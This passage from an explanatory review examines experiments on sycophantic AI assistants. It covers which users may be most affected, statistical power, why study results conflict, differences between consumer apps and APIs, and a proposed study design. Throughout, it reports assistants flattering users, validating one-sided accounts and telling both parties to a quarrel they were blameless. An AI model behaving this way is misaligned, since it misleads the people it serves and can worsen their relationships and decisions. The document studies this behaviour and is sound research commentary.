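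All these tactics depend on the user suspecting a problem. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that people who are isolated, mentally ill or looking for therapeutic support may be the least likely to learn about AI's limits by themselves, and suggests public campaigns and school lessons to reach them. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather developers changed the assistants, for example to present several perspectives or ask questions before giving an opinion. The woman would then hear her brother's possible reasons without having to suspect that anything was missing.

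## Who is most affected

Users who are lonely, new to AI or eager for approval may seek validation from sycophantic AI more often than others, but that does not mean each validating reply changes them more. Suppose a lonely woman talks to a flattering assistant every night, and a man with many friends consults it once a month. Even if each conversation affects them equally, she may change more over a year because she has about thirty times as many. An experiment that gave each of them one conversation would correctly find no difference in its effect.

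To find out who is more easily affected, researchers look for moderators, which are traits or circumstances that make an effect stronger or weaker. They compare a sycophantic assistant's effect on one group, such as people with few friends, with its effect on another. Surveys of who uses AI most cannot measure this difference.

### Who turns to AI for support

*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compares 168 people's answers to an attachment questionnaire with their ChatGPT histories. People with high attachment anxiety, who tend to fear rejection and want reassurance, were more dependent on ChatGPT and more emotionally engaged with it. Those with high attachment avoidance, who dislike relying on others, were less likely to trust it. PsyPost's *Narcissistic individuals are more prone to problematic use of generative AI* describes research linking narcissism to problematic use.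 The researchers attributed the link partly to a competitive, individualistic outlook.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who used AI for companionship scored about one point lower on a short loneliness questionnaire than those who did not. Among the users, however, lonelier people were more dependent on it (a correlation of 0.40). AI may relieve loneliness while the loneliest users rely on it most, or less lonely people may be more willing to try it. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between using AI companions and greater well-being was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites research linking intensive use and weak support from other people to lower well-being.

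Zhang and colleagues found that the people who used Character.AI most intensively at the first survey tended to still use it intensively about a year later, and to use it more for companionship. These studies help show who is most exposed to AI, but none compared a sycophantic assistant with a franker one.

### Personality and attitudes to AI

In their experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effects depended on age, gender, personality, familiarity with AI and attitudes to it. Few of these traits mattered. In the written-dilemma experiment that varied the tone, sycophancy had a stronger effect on how right people felt if they had a more positive attitude to AI, and the effect grew by 0.30 points for each point on the attitude scale. The link with attitude was not significant in the live chats.

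The results for willingness to make amends are more consistent. In both experiments, sycophancy reduced it by about 0.2 points more for each additional point on the attitude scale. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of traits tested, but their similarity makes chance a less likely explanation.

The other differences deserve less weight. Across these two experiments, the team ran about 250 tests of whether a trait changed an effect. Only 12 gave p-values below 0.05 before correction, and chance alone would produce about 13. One of the 12 suggested that sycophancy increased women's wish to return to the assistant more than men's, but this could easily be a coincidence.

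In the experiment that varied who participants were told had written the reply, sycophancy had a stronger effect on how right people felt and on their intention to make amends when they saw the adviser as more objective. This may be because people are more easily influenced by an adviser they think is impartial. But participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called it objective because it had persuaded them. The result therefore does not show that researchers could identify susceptible people in advance.

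No trait significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on people's trust, their view of the replies' quality or their wish to return. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". The experiments show that sycophancy can influence ordinary adults, but they don't show that it influences all of them equally.

### Social ties and trust in AI

In preregistered tests from their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects on the four primary outcomes did not depend significantly on the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. The social network result is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether lonely people are more susceptible. However, loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants, so someone with many friends can still be lonely.

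The team's shorter studies also found few differences. People rated the sycophantic assistant's support similarly regardless of how often they used AI. After talking to it, they expected to need more effort to make someone else understand their situation. This effect did not depend on how close they were to that person, though it was slightly larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

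The averages that Ibrahim and colleagues report cannot establish their claim that sycophancy can have lasting effects "even on the median user". The sycophantic assistant made people more inclined to ask it for advice, relative to friends and family, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. That average would be the same if everyone had shifted by 0.19 or if one person in ten had shifted by 1.9 and the rest had stayed the same.

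Researchers could look for the second pattern without knowing which trait makes people susceptible. If a tenth of users shifted that much, the standard deviation of answers would be about 15% larger in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

### Experience with AI

In their experiment on thirty kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann compared 1,029 people who used AI at least weekly with 481 who used it less often. They also compared people who used AI for personal advice with those who did not. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each assistant changed the gap in choices between people who leaned opposite ways, compared with no chat. A negative number means their choices moved closer together.

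| Participants | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI at least weekly | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Used AI less often | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Used AI for personal advice | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Did not use AI for personal advice | −0.18 | +0.07 |

The baseline assistant moved weekly users significantly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect flattery and correct for it. If so, weekly users should also have coped better with the more sycophantic assistant, but they did not.

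Another explanation is that frequent users follow AI advice more readily. They rated their chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. Following advice more readily would also explain why extra sycophancy seemed to reduce convergence more among weekly users (by 0.23) than among the others (by 0.06). Frequent users may therefore gain more from an ordinary assistant but also lose more when it becomes more flattering. These estimates are imprecise, so this is only a possibility.

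The more sycophantic assistant brought the choices of people who ask AI for personal advice closer together, although such people might seem especially vulnerable. Among people who did not use AI this way, choices moved slightly apart. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.01), but it was one of several such comparisons and needs to be replicated. The researchers also chose which decisions participants faced, so the experiment did not test advice about users' own problems.

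### Why missing differences prove little

Researchers need far more people to show that an effect differs between two groups than to show that it exists. Suppose 400 people use a sycophantic assistant and 400 use a neutral one, and half of each group is lonely. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing the two groups. To find out whether loneliness changes the effect, they have to estimate it separately for the 400 lonely people and the 400 others, then subtract one estimate from the other. The difference is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average effect.

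The table shows how likely such an experiment is to detect a difference between the two effects, using the usual threshold for significance.

| True difference between the effects (d) | Chance of detecting it with 800 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 12,600 |
| 0.20 | 29% | 3,100 |
| 0.30 | 56% | 1,400 |
| 0.40 | 81% | 800 |

The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants, and sycophancy reduced their repair intention by about d = 0.26 on average. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups if their effects differed by about 0.40, with an effect of about 0.46 in one and 0.06 in the other. Correcting for testing twenty or so traits would raise the necessary difference to about 0.55.

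Detecting a difference half as large as the average effect requires about 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. The estimate of the difference is twice as uncertain, which multiplies the required sample by four, and the difference is half as large, which multiplies it by four again. For an average effect of 0.20, the required sample rises from about 800 people to 12,600.

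The three-week trial had about 680 people in its sycophantic and neutral groups. By the same calculation, if the shift towards asking the assistant for advice was three times as large in the half of participants with weaker social ties as in the other half, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference. Its repeated measurements may have improved the odds somewhat, but its null result is still weak evidence that social ties do not matter.

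### The evidence on each trait

| Who might be more easily affected | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People with a positive attitude to AI | Supported, but not for every outcome |
| People who see the adviser as objective | Supported, but persuasion may be the cause of this view |
| People who seldom use AI | Some support with an ordinary assistant, none with a more sycophantic one |
| People who ask AI for personal advice | Contradicted by one experiment, which did not cover their own problems |
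| People with weak social ties | No support, but the test could easily have missed a difference |
| Lonely people | Untested; studies have measured use and dependence |
| People who need approval | Untested; agreeableness made no clear difference |
| People who know little about the subject | Untested |
| People who know little about how AI works | Untested |
| Older and younger adults | No clear difference |
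| Teenagers | Untested |
| People with a mental illness | Untested |

Agreeableness is a poor measure of the need for approval, because an agreeable person is considerate and cooperative but may not care much about praise. Self-verification theory suggests that people with a low opinion of themselves could enjoy an assistant's praise without believing it. They might then use the assistant more than others do but change their minds less. To test this, researchers would need to measure self-esteem before the conversation and belief in the praise afterwards.

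The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues involved only novices, so it cannot show whether experts would have done better. Agreement might encourage experts just as easily, but it would do them less harm because they are wrong less often. An experiment could separate these effects by giving experts harder problems than novices, so that both groups are wrong equally often.

General knowledge of AI may offer little protection. Familiarity with AI made no clear difference in the conflict experiments, and a short lesson about ChatGPT did not significantly reduce how many wrong suggestions students followed. But neither study tested whether people understood that an assistant might agree with them automatically.

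Participants in the conflict experiments were 38 years old on average. Age did not clearly change the effects, but this is weak evidence about teenagers. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers had talked to AI instead of people about something serious, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. Young people may therefore hear a lot of sycophantic advice, whether or not they are especially susceptible to it.

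The most important gap in the evidence concerns mental illness, because the severe cases in chat logs and lawsuits often involve people who were in crisis. Those records have no comparison group, and ordinary experiments include too few people with any particular illness. An experiment with 800 participants, 10% of whom had the illness, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least d = 0.66. Deliberately giving a sycophantic assistant to people in crisis would also be unethical. A company could more safely release a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users first. Researchers could then compare the two halves among users who had agreed to share their medical history.

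## Why the experiments disagree: comparison groups, strength of flattery and outcomes

Researchers have reached different conclusions about sycophancy partly because they designed their experiments differently. The table shows the main comparison in each.

| Experiment | Compared with | Strength of the sycophancy | Stakes | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Challenging assistant | Similar to products of 2025 | A real but minor past conflict | Perceived rightness, repair intention | Felt more in the right, less willing to make amends |
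| Bo and colleagues | Corrective assistant | Went along with mistakes | A practice exercise | Quality of a repaired program | Much worse |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Examples chosen to fit the user's guess | A short puzzle | Finding the rule, confidence | Fewer found it, confidence rose |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | Chat about pets | Told to validate the user | An opinion | Attitude extremity, certainty | Both rose |
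| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Neutral assistant | Told to affirm the user | Participants' own problems | Whom people ask for advice, social satisfaction | Small shift towards AI, slightly less satisfied |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | One mild and one strong version | Opinions and practice emails | Opinion change, email quality | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, baseline | No chat | Fairly typical of current models | Usually a few dollars | Choices of people who leaned opposite ways | Moved closer together |
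| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | No chat | Stronger than 102 other models | Usually a few dollars | Choices of people who leaned opposite ways | No clear change |

Sycophantic assistants look worst beside an assistant that criticised or corrected people, and best beside no assistant at all.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

Suppose researchers recruit people who have recently quarrelled with a friend. They assign them at random to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, and then ask everyone how right they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The sycophantic group averages 5.2. The other scores, also invented, are:

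| Group | Average | How the sycophantic group differs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging assistant | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| Neutral assistant | 4.9 | +0.3 |
| No AI | 5.4 | −0.2 |

The sycophantic assistant looks very harmful compared with the challenging one and mildly harmful compared with the neutral one. Compared with using no AI, it seems to have made people slightly humbler, perhaps because even an agreeable assistant mentioned the friend's feelings once or twice. All three comparisons are accurate, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding how much affirmation to remove needs the comparison with the neutral assistant, while someone deciding whether to ask an AI at all needs the comparison with no AI.

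Conlon and Schwardmann's results also depend on the comparison group. Without the no-chat group, they could have reported only that extra sycophancy left people with opposing leanings about 0.18 standard deviations further apart, which would have looked like evidence of harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave users "worse off than if they had not sought advice at all", but they could not test this because they had no group that went without advice.

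Comparison groups do not explain every disagreement. Rathje and colleagues compared their sycophantic assistant with a chat about pets, which gave no advice on gun control, and still found that opinions became 2.68 points more extreme. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, that rise would widen the gap between the two sides by about 0.19 standard deviations. For the more sycophantic assistant in the experiment on thirty decisions, the top of the 95% interval is a widening of only about 0.04 standard deviations. The conversion is rough, but the two results probably do differ, perhaps because of the subject, the strength of the flattery or the measurement of opinions instead of choices.

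### Why a neutral assistant is hard to build

Cheng and colleagues tested only approval and disapproval because people may read a neutral reply as approval. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she read her husband's messages because he had been acting strangely. It replies that she was worried and that he may value his privacy. She expected to be told off, so she may take this as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a second call to the model to strip validation from each neutral reply. They built the challenging assistant from the same instructions, but added a hidden exchange in which a user appears to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions. They checked that the assistants differed as intended by testing them before the study, having a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asking participants how much their assistant had validated or challenged them.

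This makes an assistant impartial, but not necessarily fair. If the husband had been threatening his wife, she had a good reason to look at his messages, and an assistant that won't say so is withholding support she deserves. To compare sycophancy with accurate advice, and not just with impartial advice, researchers have to find out who was right, which usually requires hearing both sides.

### How strong the flattery was

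Researchers sometimes make an assistant far more sycophantic than any product. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a random rating of the high-sycophancy chatbot would exceed one of the low-sycophancy chatbot about 95% of the time (d = 2.32). Such an experiment can show that sycophancy is able to affect people, but not how much ordinary products affect them. It may also underestimate the effect of subtler flattery, because people can discount flattery they notice.

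This criticism applies to some experiments more than others. The sycophantic assistant in the live chats about conflicts endorsed users' actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. But Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant ranked above all 102 other models they tested for sycophancy, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Their baseline assistant was more sycophantic than 73.5% of the models.

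Comparisons with a default model can miss part of sycophancy's effect, because the default is sycophantic too. On one set of opinion questions, the default model used by Naveed and Fain agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, about halfway between the accuracy-first version (54.8%) and the strongly sycophantic one (89.5%).

The experiment on thirty decisions gives a rough idea of how one-sided an assistant has to be before users' views diverge. Across tasks and assistants, each additional percentage point in the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence between people who leaned opposite ways. If that pattern continued, their views would start to move apart once the share reached about 80%, slightly above the more sycophantic assistant's 77%.

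This extrapolation rests on correlations, and the threshold could differ for other subjects, but it may help reconcile the results. The sycophantic assistant in the live chats rarely discussed the other person's point of view, so conversations about a quarrel could easily be more one-sided than ones about a savings account.

The experiments also tested different kinds of sycophancy, and Ye and colleagues warn that researchers cannot meaningfully combine results for such different behaviours. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 studied open agreement on checkable claims and only one studied subtle affirmation of a user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work. An average across all experiments would mostly reflect which kinds of sycophancy researchers chose to study.

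### Consumer apps and newer models

Researchers usually reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it messages. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, memory and safety features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether the means of access affects sycophancy by submitting the same accounts of personal conflicts both ways and collecting 57,000 replies.

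The table shows how often four behaviours appeared overall: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and telling each side of the same quarrel that they were not at fault.

| Assistant | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Experiments that use an unmodified model through its API may therefore underestimate how sycophantic ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are in everyday use. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, mainly because it told both parties they were not at fault in 82.3% of quarrels through the API but only 43.0% on its website. The test covered single messages, and some of the validation and tact it counted as sycophancy may have been appropriate. ChatGPT is also not more sycophantic than the API in every respect. Klem and Peters describe earlier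 research on longer conversations in which GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the API than in ChatGPT.

Another concern is that much of the evidence comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Cheng and colleagues used it in all three of their experiments, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version for studies they ran in early 2026. If assistants had since become much franker, these results would mainly be of historical interest.

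The available comparisons do not show a steady decline in sycophancy:

- Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend among models released since 2024.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, reports an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.
- OpenAI said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model remained substantially sycophantic on a test of personal advice.

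Results from GPT-4o may therefore still be relevant, but newer models could be more persuasive even if they don't flatter people more, as GPT-5.2 seemed to be in the experiment on thirty decisions when it was told to support people's leanings.

### What people say and what they do

The conflict experiments measured participants' intentions rather than their behaviour, and the letters participants wrote in the survey were not sent. In the three-week trial, participants reported how much time they spent with others. This is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it relies on their memory and honesty.

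The experiments with the most concrete outcomes do not all agree. Students repaired programs badly with a sycophantic assistant, while people making paid decisions made smaller errors after talking to one than with no chat. The student experiment compared the sycophantic assistant with one that had help finding the students' mistakes, so the comparison group remains a problem even when experiments measure performance instead of intentions.

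Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers expect. This is a particular risk when people read a verdict on a conflict and then immediately rate how right they were, and it is also a risk when they rate the same political opinion before and after a conversation. Real payments give people a reason to answer for themselves, although the sums were small. Social satisfaction in the three-week trial may be less vulnerable, because participants are less likely to guess that an assistant's manner could affect how satisfying they find time with friends.

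A model's behaviour can also change if its instructions mention an experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann told their model that it was talking to a research participant. When they removed that sentence from the instructions and regenerated the baseline assistant's opening replies, the share of supporting arguments was 62.0% instead of 64.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Problems, participants and time

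The experiment on thirty decisions is weak evidence of how sycophantic AI affects people who ask about their marriage, because they have more at stake and the assistant gets only one side of the story. We also can't learn much from the conflict experiments about its effect on people who ask about a tax bill.

Most of the participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, and the effects could differ in other populations. Cheng and colleagues note that their results probably reflect American social norms, which could matter for behaviour such as apologising. In the experiment on thirty decisions, 58.7% of participants had a four-year college degree, compared with 33.6% of US adults. Better-educated people may be quicker to use a fact the assistant mentions, or better at finding reasons to stick to their first choice, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

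The conversations were short too. Those in the experiment on thirty decisions averaged about nine messages, counting both sides. Each session in the three-week trial lasted 7 to 20 turns, but the assistant did not remember earlier sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy, so an assistant that remembers its user could have a stronger effect.

### Small effects and a billion users

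Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects on individuals can add up to meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. For example, suppose 100 million people regularly ask an assistant for personal advice, and 5% of them would be seriously unhappy with their social lives if the assistant were neutral. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and sycophancy lowers everyone's by 0.20 standard deviations, the share who are that unhappy would rise to about 7.4%, or 2.4 million more people. The average user would hardly notice a change.

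The calculation assumes that everyone's satisfaction falls by the same amount, that the fall lasts, and that real products differ from a neutral assistant as much as the experimental one did. Applying the estimate to a large number of users does not make it more reliable. If the true effect were 0.05, the increase would be about 540,000 people, and if the original result were a fluke, there would be no increase.

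Benefits also have to be multiplied by the number of users. The baseline assistant in the experiment on thirty decisions produced a small gain in accuracy, which could prevent many bad decisions across a billion users. The number of users is a good reason to study small effects carefully, but it does not determine whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

### A study that could settle most of the dispute

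Researchers could recruit people who are in a real conflict, along with the other person involved. Both would describe what happened, and the participant would rate how right they had been. Independent judges would then read both accounts and decide whether the participant owed an apology, so the researchers could tell in which cases an apology would be a good outcome.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to discuss the conflict with a default assistant in its ordinary app, discuss it with a neutral assistant, or spend the same time writing about it without AI. A browser extension could block AI services for the last group, as in the trial that had people give up ChatGPT. Six weeks later, the researchers would ask the other person in the conflict whether the participant had apologised or tried to put things right. That person would not know which group the participant was in.

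If participants who owed an apology made one less often after using the default assistant than after writing alone, ordinary sycophantic advice would be doing harm. If those two groups apologised equally often but the neutral assistant's group apologised more, the default assistant would not be making matters worse, but a better design could help. Results from participants who owed no apology would show whether the neutral assistant had persuaded people to apologise needlessly.

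To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in apologies from 50% to 40% between two groups, the researchers would need about 385 people who owed an apology in each group. If half of all participants owed one, the study would need about 2,300 participants, plus as many people on the other side of their quarrels, before allowing for dropouts. Couples and friends who both agree to take part probably have milder conflicts than those who refuse, so the results might not apply to the most bitter quarrels.
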